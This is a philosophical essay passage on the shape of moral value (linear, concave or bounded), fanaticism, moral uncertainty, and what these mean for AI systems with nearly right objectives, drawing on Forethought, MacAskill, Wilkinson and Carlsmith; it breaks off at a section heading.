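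There are also reasons to doubt that near-misses are worse than complete misses. Aiming an AI at the worst outcome takes as much precision as aiming it at the best, so a crude failure is unlikely to do it. The scenario with unhappy minds needs much less precision, but Tomasik points out that an AI with nearly human values might at least avoid causing the most extreme agony. A paperclip maximizer would not avoid it if simulating suffering minds were useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer conscious minds than a perfectly aligned AI. Tomasik has no firm view on which kind of AI would cause more suffering overall.

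An AI that matches its developers' values exactly could also cause harm if those values are slightly wrong. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with today's values could lock in today's moral mistakes. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and Forethought thinks their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being so far. If it outweighs all of those gains, a civilization that took the same farming practices to 10^22 stars would have a small negative yield at each one.

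## Is value linear, concave or bounded in resources?

The wasteful AI, which gets 1 percent of the possible good out of every star, loses 99 percent of the achievable value if value is linear in resources, and almost none if value has a low ceiling. Forethought sorts moral views by a related test, based on the futures that might follow if humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A view is fussy if, on that view, very few of those futures (less than 1 percent, say) reach half the value of the best feasible one, and easygoing if many do.

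Like Forethought's product model, the test covers only futures that nobody steers toward the best outcome, so it doesn't establish how well an AI with nearly right objectives would do. A future with a low score could also be good. In a 2026 online discussion, Fin Moorhouse pointed out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be far better than today's world.

### The case for linear value

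Suppose people settle two galaxies too far apart to affect each other. If the value of what happens in one doesn't depend on what happens in the other, and location doesn't matter in itself, two equally good galaxies are worth twice as much as one. Philosophers call this independence separability, and Forethought argues that only linear views are separable at large scales. The best-known linear view is the total view in population ethics.

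Separability has to cover gambles as well as definite outcomes. The number of well-used stars and the square root of that number rank definite futures in the same order, but they rank some gambles differently. Suppose value is the square root, and we can settle one star for certain or take a 60 percent chance of settling two. If the rest of the universe is empty, the certain star is better, with an expected value of 1 against 0.85. If a distant region already has a hundred good stars, the gamble is better, because the square root curve is much straighter at that scale. Someone who thinks the distant region should make no difference has a reason to reject the square root.

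Another argument considers what each individual can expect to gain. Suppose a single coin toss would give a thousand people either one unit of well-being each or nothing at all, and the alternative is 0.4 units each for certain. The coin toss has a higher expected gain for everyone, at 0.5 units. But on the bounded function x/(x + 1), where x is the total gain, the certain option is worth 0.998 and the coin toss only 0.5. Anyone who accepts that function must therefore prefer an option that gives everyone less in expectation. In a 2025 online debate about the long-term future, one participant asked who counts for less if the total isn't a plain sum. A possible answer is that nobody does, and that a world where nobody gains is especially bad. This answer assumes that the pattern of outcomes matters in addition to each person's expected gain.

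Some views are linear in resources even though they don't appear to be. William MacAskill pointed out in the same debate that one such view is that average well-being is what matters. If even one possible being's well-being could grow in proportion to its resources, the best way to raise the average would be to give that being everything. Value could also rise faster than resources, if a large whole is worth more than the sum of its parts. Forethought sets aside views of this second kind as very implausible, because they favor accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner.

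### Fanaticism

MacAskill compared a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a utopia 20 times the size. On a linear view, the gamble is twice as good, which MacAskill found problematic. The same view implies that even a chance of slightly more than one in 10^22 of an ideal society around every reachable star, with extinction otherwise, is better than the guaranteed utopia. He found this more extreme case "wild". He considered this the worst problem facing classical utilitarianism.

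The general claim is called fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that, for any guaranteed amount of value and any probability above zero, however small, some prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the guarantee.

Fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times as large and the chance of getting it a tenth of a percent smaller, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10^21.

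Anyone who wants to avoid that ending must either refuse some trade along the way, however large the prize, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call the first option timidity, and a bounded value function is timid. Suppose the prizes are well-used stars, starting with one for certain, and the value of x stars is x/(x + 1). The first three trades are worth making and lead to a 99.7 percent chance of a thousand stars. The fourth is not worth making, because no number of stars, even an infinite number, would make up for the drop from 99.7 to 99.6 percent.

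Accepting every trade leads to a different paradox. The St. Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any prize it can pay. Whatever a player wins, they would do better to swap it for a new ticket with the same odds.

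Beckstead and Thomas prove that this trouble isn't limited to theories that maximize expected value. Every fanatical theory has to give up one of two principles, provided that betterness is transitive:

- If A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B.
- If A turns out at least as well as B no matter what happens, then A is at least as good as B.

They also show that, under modest assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any guaranteed finite prize. Forethought cites a related impossibility result for unbounded utilities by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

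These are good reasons to think that value has a ceiling, but they don't show how high it is. If value leveled off only beyond the 10^22 reachable stars, the St. Petersburg gamble would have a finite value and the paradox would disappear, but the wasteful AI would still lose 99 percent of the value.

### Wilkinson's defense and the replies

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. One argument relies on Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every outcome in both becomes, say, a thousand times as valuable. Someone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept that a tiny difference in probability can matter more than any difference in the size of the prize.

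Bounded functions violate Scale Independence, as MacAskill's gamble shows. The choice is between a certain utopia of 100 billion people and a 10 percent chance of one with 2 trillion, with extinction otherwise. Suppose 100 billion people count as one well-used star (x = 1), and other societies scale in proportion. On the function x/(x + 1), the certain utopia is worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.1, so the certain utopia is better, as common sense suggests. If both populations are a thousand times smaller, the choice is between a happy society of 100 million people and a 10 percent chance of 2 billion, again with extinction otherwise. The function is almost linear at this scale, so the gamble is worth nearly twice as much as the certain option. Few people who refuse the first gamble would accept the second, so a ceiling chosen to fit the reaction to one case gives the wrong answer in the other.

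The reaction may therefore concern risk and not the size of the future. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that adjusts probabilities before multiplying them by value. If a probability p counts as p², a 10 percent chance counts as 1 percent, and MacAskill's gamble is bad at every scale, even if value is linear. But the theory still allows fanaticism. A one-in-100,000 chance would count as one in 10 billion, and multiplied by 10^22 stars, that still far outweighs one star for certain. The theory also violates the independence requirement behind the value scale, so the probability at which someone accepts a gamble would no longer measure how good a future is.

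Wilkinson's Egyptology objection is that people who reject fanaticism can end up with choices that depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, or in some galaxy they will never affect. With a bounded function, this happens because the good that already exists determines how far the function is from its upper bound.

Beckstead and Thomas construct an extreme case, which can be adapted to the value function x/(x + 1). Suppose a distant region has a 1 percent chance of containing 10^15 units of good and is otherwise empty. One project would create 10^15 units here, but only if the region is empty, and with a chance of just one in 100 trillion. A second project would create a trillion times as much whenever the region is full, so its chance of success is 1 percent, a trillion times higher. The first project still has about a thousand times the expected value, because when the region is full,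 value is already within one part in 10^15 of its ceiling.

The view that value is unlimited also conflicts with this principle. Let X be the result of a St. Petersburg gamble, and toss one more coin. If it lands heads, our region gets 2X and the distant region gets 2. If it lands tails, the amounts are reversed. Each region then has the same odds as in an ordinary St. Petersburg gamble. If we may always evaluate our own region by its odds and ignore the other, the coin-toss arrangement must be as good as one in which both regions get X. But the coin-toss arrangement yields 2X + 2 in total, which is always better than the 2X from the other arrangement. Believers in unlimited value therefore can't use the principle without restriction, and they have to explain why a restricted version still counts against their opponents.

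The debate continues. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines Beckstead and Thomas's case about distant regions and Wilkinson's Indology objection, which is that opponents of fanaticism fail to rank gambles as they already know they would if they learned more. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the premises of the Egyptology argument against objections from Russell and others. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, respond to Wilkinson's original paper.

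Scale Independence looks like the easier premise to resist, since it seems reasonable to accept odds for a small stake that one would refuse if everything were at stake. Wilkinson answers that this makes sense for money or apples, which are only useful for other things, but not for moral value, since one more unit of value is always an improvement of one unit. That is true by definition, but it leaves open whether another good life always adds one unit. Wilkinson assumes the total view, on which it does. The argument is therefore strong against people who accept the total view and want to avoid fanaticism, but weaker against people who already doubt the total view.

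Maximizing expected value pays off over many repeated choices, but the philosopher Bradley Monton objects that a person lives only once and makes too few choices for long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so long shots will pay off for the world as a whole. This reply works for the charitable donations that Wilkinson mainly discusses, but not for an AI that stakes the whole future on one gamble, because losing would cause extinction and leave no later gambles to make up for the loss. Wilkinson also thinks it plausible that the universe contains infinitely many decision-makers, in which case some other civilization would win its gamble, though that may not reassure people who care about this one.

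### How much does intuition show?

MacAskill argued in the 2025 debate that if value has a ceiling, it is probably very low on a cosmic scale. He thought people accept a ceiling because of common-sense reactions to cases like the utopia, and those reactions imply that a single flourishing solar system would have more than half the maximum possible value. Another participant had pointed out that value could level off much higher, leaving room for futures many orders of magnitude better than ours, and MacAskill agreed that this was possible in principle. The paradoxes of unlimited value are a separate reason to accept a ceiling, but they are compatible with a ceiling at any height, so the case for a low one depends almost entirely on intuition.

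Someone can refuse MacAskill's gamble without thinking that value has an upper limit. The function ln(1 + x) has no upper limit, and it gives the certain utopia a value of 0.69 and the gamble 0.30. But it also gives the utopia just 1.4 percent of the value of the best use of 10^22 stars, so a 2 percent chance of that future would be better than a certain utopia. For the utopia to have more than half the value of the best future, as MacAskill says it does on the common-sense view, the function has to flatten much faster than a logarithm.

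People may also like the certain utopia for reasons unrelated to its size. One participant suggested that it appeals because it guarantees a future for people alive today, many of whom have goals that need few resources. We could test this by imagining that both the certain utopia and the larger one would be full of strangers a million years from now. If the certain one then seems much less attractive, the original reaction was mostly about what we owe to living people.

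Another participant asked whether identical lives add less value than different ones. If they do, and only so many different good lives are possible, then value would level off for a principled reason. This is one of the better arguments for a ceiling on value, but the ceiling it supports probably isn't low, since a hundred billion lives seem unlikely to include every kind of good life.

Forethought mentions evidence that people are often insensitive to scale, for instance in how much they say they would pay for charitable programs of different sizes. Most of this insensitivity is probably error rather than evidence that value itself levels off. If the surveys reflected the true shape of value, the ceiling would be somewhere around the size of a large charity project, and a utopia of a hundred billion people would be hardly better than one of a few million, which almost nobody believes. Beckstead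 and Thomas draw on work by Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene to argue that untrained intuition does very badly with large numbers of people.

People also misjudge small probabilities. Wilkinson describes a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Most people would correct these judgments once the mistake was pointed out. Such mistakes are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a one-in-10^22 chance of anything is worthless.

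The difficulty of grasping very large numbers is a weaker reason to distrust the reaction to MacAskill's gamble, where the probability is 10 percent and the prize is 20 times as large. MacAskill understood those numbers, as most people can, and still objected. Intuition is therefore fair evidence against simply multiplying total well-being by probability. But it is poor evidence about how many stars it takes to get halfway to the best possible future, because nobody has reliable intuitions about numbers like 10^22.

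Forethought gives another reason to think we overrate the common-sense utopia. People often believe that life would be nearly perfect if they had some particular thing, and then want more once they have it. The inhabitants of the utopia might likewise see much room for improvement. Or they might not notice what was missing, because a society can adjust its preferences until mediocre conditions satisfy it.

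### A ceiling on the universe

Even a view that puts a low ceiling on value may not be easygoing. The ceiling most naturally applies to the value of the whole universe. Leading theories imply that the universe is much larger than the part we can observe, and Forethought thinks it very likely that other civilizations exist somewhere in it. Humans would then add only a little to a large existing total, and over such a small range a smooth value function is nearly linear.

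The table applies x/(x + 1) to all the good stars in the universe. Humanity would make the largest difference it could by using 10^22 stars perfectly, and the table shows what share of that difference each of two futures achieves.

| Good stars elsewhere | Common-sense utopia around one star | 1 percent of the possible good from each of 10^22 stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
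| 1 million | 10^-6 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 10^-20 | 0.5 |
| 10^22 | 2 × 10^-22 | 0.02 |
| 10^25 | 10^-22 | 0.01 |

A hundred good stars elsewhere would be enough to reduce the utopia from half of the achievable value to 1 percent. The wasteful AI's share drops to one half only when the good elsewhere matches the 10^20 stars' worth that the AI creates. If the rest of the universe contains much more than that, value is close to linear in what humanity adds, and the AI loses 99 percent of the achievable value. The loss is this large even though humanity's contribution would be a tiny part of the whole, because the share of value lost compares only the differences that humanity could make. If the good elsewhere is infinite, value is already at its ceiling, no human choice changes it, and the share of value lost is undefined.

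Uncertainty about which beings matter has a similar effect. If insects matter morally, the world contains far more well-being and suffering than if only humans do, so each individual counts for less if total value has an upper limit. Someone unsure about insects would then act mainly on the possibility that few beings matter, because a single act would make the most difference in that case. A participant in the 2025 debate worried that this pushes non-linear views toward egoism, because the smallest group that could matter is oneself alone.

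However, a small contribution doesn't have approximately linear value on every curve. Suppose value is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the number of good stars in the universe minus the number of equally bad ones. Adding good stars elsewhere shrinks the value of everything humanity could do by the same factor, so a one-star utopia has 63 percent of the achievable value however many good stars exist elsewhere. This curve is both bounded above and easygoing, and Forethought's argument doesn't cover it.

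But the curve is very steep below zero. A universe with 20 more bad stars than good ones would have a value of about −485 million, so even a one-in-485-million chance of it would cancel the value of a perfect universe. People who find fanaticism about vast goods absurd are unlikely to prefer a function that gives so much weight to modest harms.

### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, so that the utopia keeps its high score however many other civilizations exist. Forethought objects that such views can violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Wilkinson considers it overwhelmingly plausible that a dominating option is better. Expected value theory, ordinary risk aversion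 and fanaticism are all compatible with that principle.

Suppose aliens have created either 10 units of good or none, with equal probability. Humanity can follow a steady plan or a variable one.

| | No good elsewhere | 10 units elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Steady plan: humanity adds | 11 | 11 |
| Total for the universe | 11 | 21 |
| Variable plan: humanity adds | 22 | 2 |
| Total for the universe | 22 | 12 |

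The steady plan gives the universe an even chance of 11 or 21 units, and the variable plan an even chance of 12 or 22, so the variable plan dominates. But if we apply x/(x + 1) to what humanity adds, the steady plan scores 0.92 and the variable plan 0.81, so the plan that is worse for the universe gets the higher score. Forethought refers readers to *On the desire to make a difference*, by Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and MacAskill, for a fuller discussion of the problem.

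A defender can reply that humanity isn't responsible for what aliens do. That is sensible for praise and blame, but it is an odd claim about how good outcomes are, since the good that aliens create is as real as ours. An AI that followed such a function would also sometimes pass up a better universe for a steadier human contribution.

Some views with a low ceiling on the difference humanity can make are still fussy because they count goods and harms separately, so a single bad star can cancel half of the achievable value. Forethought concludes that the easygoing views are those that subtract harms from goods before applying the ceiling, but it objects that these views can imply that extinction is better than a very promising future if harm has no floor. If the good is capped at 1 and each net bad star subtracts 1, a future with slightly more than a one-in-10^22 chance of 10^22 bad stars would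 be worse than extinction, even if it were otherwise certain to be perfect. A floor removes this result but leads to other objectionable ones. If the future already contained a thousand more bad stars than good ones, a 50 percent chance of breaking even would justify a 50 percent chance of adding any amount of further misery.

Forethought concludes that an easygoing view is unlikely to be right because only a narrow range of possible views qualifies. The objections to those views are serious, but the narrowness of the range is weak evidence against them. The number of categories depends on who drew up the classification, and a view that takes up one category out of six could still be the most plausible. Fussy views also differ in which errors they treat as serious. Linear views count waste as a serious loss, while views that count harms separately do the same for rare harms.

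### Views without a single scale

Using any of these shapes means assuming that a moral view can compare any two prospects, which Forethought calls a very substantive assumption. Giving it up is one way out of the dispute about fanaticism. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a forum post about a paper by philosopher Christian Tarsney, reports his argument that people who firmly reject fanaticism must either give up some extremely plausible principles or prefer a series of swaps that leaves them with something worse than they started with. Tarsney suggests that skeptics instead adopt permissivism, on which preferences are incomplete and neither the long shot nor the sure thing has to be better.

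One way to model an incomplete view is as a set of value functions, where one option is better than another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose the set contains two functions, a linear function and x/(x + 1) applied to the difference humanity makes. Both rank a 60 percent chance of the best feasible future above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. At 10 percent their rankings differ, so neither option is better. The two functions also give different results for the wasteful AI, and nothing in the view determines which function is right, so the view is neither fussy nor easygoing about this AI.

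Incomplete views also make it harder to judge an AI one step at a time. An AI could swap a guaranteed utopia for the 10 percent gamble, then swap the gamble for a guaranteed utopia slightly smaller than the first. The view permits each swap, but the result is clearly worse than the starting point. People with such a view would have to judge an AI's whole plan.

Other views reject the idea that outcomes are good or bad from an impartial standpoint, and judge an agent by whether it breaks promises or takes deadly risks with other people's lives. A person can also combine linear value with a rule against fanatical gambles. By that person's standards, an AI that simply maximized exactly the right value function would still do something terrible, and measuring the distance between its objective and true value would not reveal the problem because the distance would be zero.

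## What if the right shape is unknown?

None of the arguments for a linear, concave or bounded shape is decisive, so a careful person might give some credence to several shapes and would then need a way to combine them to judge how bad a near-miss is. Forethought gives an example with three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. On the linear view, value has no limit in either direction. On the ceiling-only view, good things can add only a limited amount of value, but harm has no limit. On the ceiling-and-floor view, both have limits. All three views give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, but they assign different values to other futures.

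| Future | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The average value of a common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. Someone with these credences should regard a guaranteed utopia as about as good as a gamble with a 53 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 47 percent chance of extinction. The wasteful AI, which gets 1 percent of the possible good from every star, scores 0.01 on the linear view and almost 1 on the other two. Its average is 0.67, so it loses a third of the achievable value.

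### The missing unit

Both averages set extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 in every column, which assumes that the difference between the two matters equally on all three views. Forethought calls this choice arbitrary. A person's preferences among gambles fix the ratios within each column, but they don't show how a unit in one column compares with a unit in another.

When someone is unsure between two views, the choice of where to make them agree can determine which one controls the decision. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) consider someone unsure whether total or average well-being matters. If the two views are scaled to give a change equal importance in a world with one person, the total view determines almost every real choice, because its stakes are multiplied by a population of billions.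 If they are scaled to match in a world with 10^100 people, the average view determines almost every choice. In both cases, this can happen even when the person has much higher credence in the other view.

Matching the views at extinction and the best future also makes the result depend on astronomy. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always counts as 1, then on the linear view that discovery cuts the value of any fixed improvement, such as one well-used star, to less than a billionth of what it was, while on a view with a low ceiling the improvement keeps its value. Forethought considers it absurd that learning about distant galaxies should make the linear view irrelevant to choices whose effects haven't changed.

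The objection also applies to a scale that matches the views at the worst and best futures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a separate reason to reject that scale. Suppose someone has 99 percent credence in a utilitarian view whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent in a view that absolutely forbids lying. If the scale gives both views the same range, one lie is as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. This person would then be forbidden to lie to a murderer at the door to save their own family, even if their credence in the absolutist view were only 0.000001 percent.

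### Variance and pairwise comparison

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose to equalize the variance of the views instead. They assign a prior probability to each option, calculate the standard deviation of each view's values, and divide the values by it. They aim for "equal say," where views with equal credence have equal influence on decisions. A view that rates every option the same has no influence, so they measure a view's influence by its distance from such a view. With ordinary straight-line distance, this influence is proportional to the standard deviation. Other measures of distance support other scales, but a second argument, based on how much each view gains from a small increase in its credence, also supports equalizing variance. The prior has to be the one the decision-maker held before seeing any evidence, since otherwise the scale would shift as they learned more.

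Forethought's other method compares the views two at a time. Harm counts in proportion to its amount on both the linear and the ceiling-only view, so a given harm should be equally bad on both. The worst feasible future is −1 in the linear column and −10,000 in the ceiling-only column, so the linear column must be multiplied by 10,000. Good futures count the same on the ceiling-only and ceiling-and-floor views, so those columns stay as they are.

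On this pairwise scale, the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on each of the other two, an average of 3,334. A common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the other two, an average of 0.87. A guaranteed utopia therefore has about 0.03 percent of the value of the best future, down from 53 percent with the same credences and views.

### A safe option and a risky one

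Forethought uses a choice between two options to show how much the scale matters. The safety-focused option has a 5 percent chance of the best future, a 90 percent chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, the expected values in the original units are:

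| Option | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999 |

A plain average gives 0.53 for the safety-focused option and −333 for the upside-focused one, which is far worse than extinction. Nearly all of the difference comes from one cell, the 10 percent chance of a future worth −10,000. On the pairwise scale, the linear column counts 10,000 times as much, so the upside-focused option's gain of 0.55 there outweighs its loss of about 1,000 on the ceiling-only view. After rescaling so that the averaged best future is worth 1, the upside-focused option scores 0.50 and the safety-focused one 0.05.

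Under equal variance, Forethought finds the two options almost equally attractive, with safety slightly ahead. This result depends on the prior, especially the probability it gives the worst future. Suppose the prior gives the best future a probability of 1 percent, gives the worst future some probability, and splits the rest evenly between a common-sense utopia and extinction.

| Prior probability of the worst future | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
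|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19 | −0.20 |

If the worst future is rarer, the ceiling-only view has a smaller standard deviation, so a 10 percent chance of that future counts for more in the comparison. People who agree on all three views, their credences and the method can still rank the options in opposite orders if they disagree about how likely a terrible future seemed before any evidence came in.

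The figures 0.0001 and −10,000 are only illustrative. On a strictly linear view, a utopia around one star would be worth about 10^-22 of the best future, and the worst future on the ceiling-only view might be around −10^22. With those figures, the plain average would rate the upside-focused option even lower, and a guaranteed utopia would be worth almost nothing on the pairwise scale. The results under equal variance would barely change, because the standard deviations grow with the values.

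### Choosing between two AI objectives

Suppose developers can give an AI one of two objectives. The modest objective reliably produces a common-sense utopia. The ambitious one might produce the best feasible future, but it might also be a near-miss that ends badly. The table gives the results for someone with one-third credence in each view. For equal variance, it uses the prior with a 1-in-2,500 chance of the worst future.

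| Common scale | Chance of the best future that makes the ambitious objective as good, if failure means extinction | Highest acceptable chance of the worst future, if the chance of the best is 60% | Share of value lost by the wasteful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 53% | 0.002% | 33% |
| Equal variance | 16% | 9% | 79% |
| Pairwise | 0.03% | 30% | 99% |

If the ambitious objective can fail only by causing extinction, the methods require different odds of success, but a 60 percent chance is enough under all of them. The disagreement is more serious if a future much worse than extinction is also possible. On the extinction-to-best scale, developers would need to be sure that the chance of the worst future was below one in 50,000, which testing could hardly establish, whereas on the pairwise scale they could accept a chance of almost one in three.

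The last column applies to near-misses that only waste resources. Someone unsure about the shape of value can't conclude that such a near-miss loses about a third of the achievable value, because the loss is much larger on both of the scales Forethought finds more plausible.

### Should the view with the highest stakes decide?

Forethought concludes that linear views should have the most influence on choices among futures better than extinction, because more is at stake on them. On the pairwise scale, a common-sense utopia is worth about the same on all three views, 1 or 0.8. Beyond that point the bounded views level off, but on the linear view there is still 10,000 times as much to gain. The effect is smaller under equal variance with the 1-in-2,500 prior, where the difference between extinction and the best future counts about four times as much on the linear view as on the ceiling-and-floor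 view.

On the pairwise scale, even if credence in linear value is only 1 percent and the other two views share the rest, a sure utopia still has less than 1 percent of the best future's value. The same credences give it 74 percent under equal variance and 79 percent on the extinction-to-best scale. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, prove a related result about population ethics. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximizing expected moral value increasingly favors the option that is best on the total and critical-level views, even for someone with little credence in either.

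Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, regards this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. If stakes count in full, a person with a tiny credence in an extreme view has to act on that view. Any moral theory also has an amplified version that ranks every option the same way but multiplies the stakes. Ordinary moral argument can't rule out the amplified version, because both versions give the same verdicts for the same reasons. Suppose someone using the pairwise scale adds a one-in-1,000 credence in a ceiling-only view with stakes a million times as high. The safety-focused option then wins easily, and the linear view no longer affects the choice.

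Equalizing the variance prevents such takeovers, but Baker objects that it also erases real differences in importance. For someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches people to take it easy, equal say would give bowling as strong a claim on their time as saving lives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. They report disagreeing among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

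Baker points out that some rival methods avoid the problem because they don't average value. Under one of them, My Favorite Theory, a person acts on the view in which they have the highest credence. A weakness of this method is that the choice can depend on whether similar views are counted separately or together. Someone with 40 percent credence in linear value and 30 percent in each of the two bounded views would follow the linear view and choose the upside-focused option. If they instead counted the bounded views as a single theory with 60 percent credence, they would choose safety, which scores higher on both bounded views.

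### Bargains about larger universes

Another rival method imagines a parliament that gives each moral view delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates vote and make deals. Wei Dai's *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014) uses this model to argue that linear views should have little influence in our universe because it is too small.

The argument starts with a deal between Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist, who think it equally likely that the universe can support about 10^120 computing operations or a vastly larger number. Tom promises Eve his whole fortune of $1 million if the universe turns out to be the smaller one, and Eve promises Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be the larger. Tom gladly accepts because almost everything he cares about lies in the larger universe. Our best current evidence points to the smaller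 one, so Tom has to pay. Delegates for linear views would have traded away their votes in the same way, leaving our choices to delegates who care little about cosmic scale.

Forethought acknowledges this objection to the dominance of linear views, which also applies to equal variance. A prior formed before learning any physics should include universes far larger than ours. If that prior gives a 1 percent chance to a universe with a billion times the resources, the standard deviations of the linear and ceiling-only views become enormous, and both views have almost no influence on choices in a universe of our size. The ceiling-and-floor view then determines nearly every choice. Under it, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the safety-focused option beats the upside-focused one by 0.77 to 0.60, and the wasteful AI loses almost no value.

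The weak point of the argument is that nobody made the deal. A total utilitarian who knows how large our universe is has no obvious reason to honor a deal they might have made without knowing its size, and Wei Dai's later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) accepts that such a person may reject the argument. But Wei Dai also told a commenter that without such deals, people can end up choosing an option that is worse than another on some of their moral views and better on none. He added that this result had made him more skeptical of the parliament.

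## Are other people's values near-misses too?

The moral parliament models one person's moral uncertainty as bargaining among different views, but views also differ between people. Your neighbor's values are probably close to yours but not identical. If strongly optimizing a slightly wrong objective leads to a nearly worthless future, then your neighbor's ideal future should be nearly worthless to you. Hardly anyone believes this, which may be a reason to doubt the argument for fragility.

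AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, a short page from 2024, gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who might both work to reduce poverty today. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently and know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a radical loss.

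### From machines to neighbors to yourself

*An even deeper atheism* extends the usual argument about AI to other people's values. The argument relies on the extremal Goodhart effect, in which two value functions that agree about familiar options disagree about the options found by a wide search. This reasoning isn't specific to machines, and it sets no threshold below which a difference is harmless.

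Carlsmith then asks how much people's values differ. Some of his friends would be content with one perfect experience on endless repeat, or with pleasant experiences that have no contact with reality, both of which Yudkowsky uses to illustrate the loss of all value. Classical and negative utilitarians think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but at the extreme one group wants a universe full of bliss and the other wants an empty one. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so even two people with the same kind of selfishness want different futures.

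Reflection might remove these differences, but the usual reasons for doubting that reflection would lead an AI to the right values also apply to people. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct wrong beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects wrong values. Nate Soares expects the first AI minds to be messy collections of parts whose final goals depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith points out that human minds fit that description too. Even people who all became classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different ideas of optimal pleasure, and would then want to fill the galaxies with different things.

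Someone who accepts every step ends up trusting nobody else with the future. They can't fully trust anyone but their present self, since a book, a love affair or a bout of indigestion might change their values slightly. This is the "deeper atheism" of the title. Yudkowsky has no faith in the universe or in alien minds but keeps some in human hearts, and a deeper atheist gives that up too.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith holds this view. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do much better than paperclips. He would give up a lot to get a universe of experience machines instead of paperclips, even though he dislikes experience machines. He argues that anyone who accepts the argument for AIs but not for people has to say which premise fails for people, and why.

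### Accepting the conclusion, or expecting agreement

One could accept the conclusion and seek as much power as possible. Forethought argues that this is usually a poor bet. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. If you spend your life increasing your power a hundredfold, you add about a millionth of that value. Suppose instead that very different minds would converge on the same values, that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and that a surviving future would achieve 10 percent of what is possible. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 also adds a millionth, and Forethought thinks a dedicated person can do better. Someone unsure which situation they are in should therefore act mostly as if convergence is likely. As Forethought admits, the argument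 doesn't work for people who are already extremely powerful, and their ambitions matter most here.

The hope that people would agree after reflection is shaky. Forethought models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between the values of two people who start in the same place grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection then leaves them ten times as far apart on average. The model assumes that nothing pulls their values together. If the arguments for one moral view are much stronger than the rest, they would pull people's values together, but they might also attract a reflective AI.

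Someone else's ideal future may be valuable to us even if we don't fully share their values. Some people expect that, after reflection, they would still want other people's preferences to be satisfied. If this makes up a fifth of what someone values, a neighbor's ideal future achieves at least a fifth of the possible value by that person's standards, however strange it looks. Forethought urges caution here because people might change enormously as they reflect, and compares the prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that they will be best friends with a classmate forever.

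### Nobody optimizes that hard

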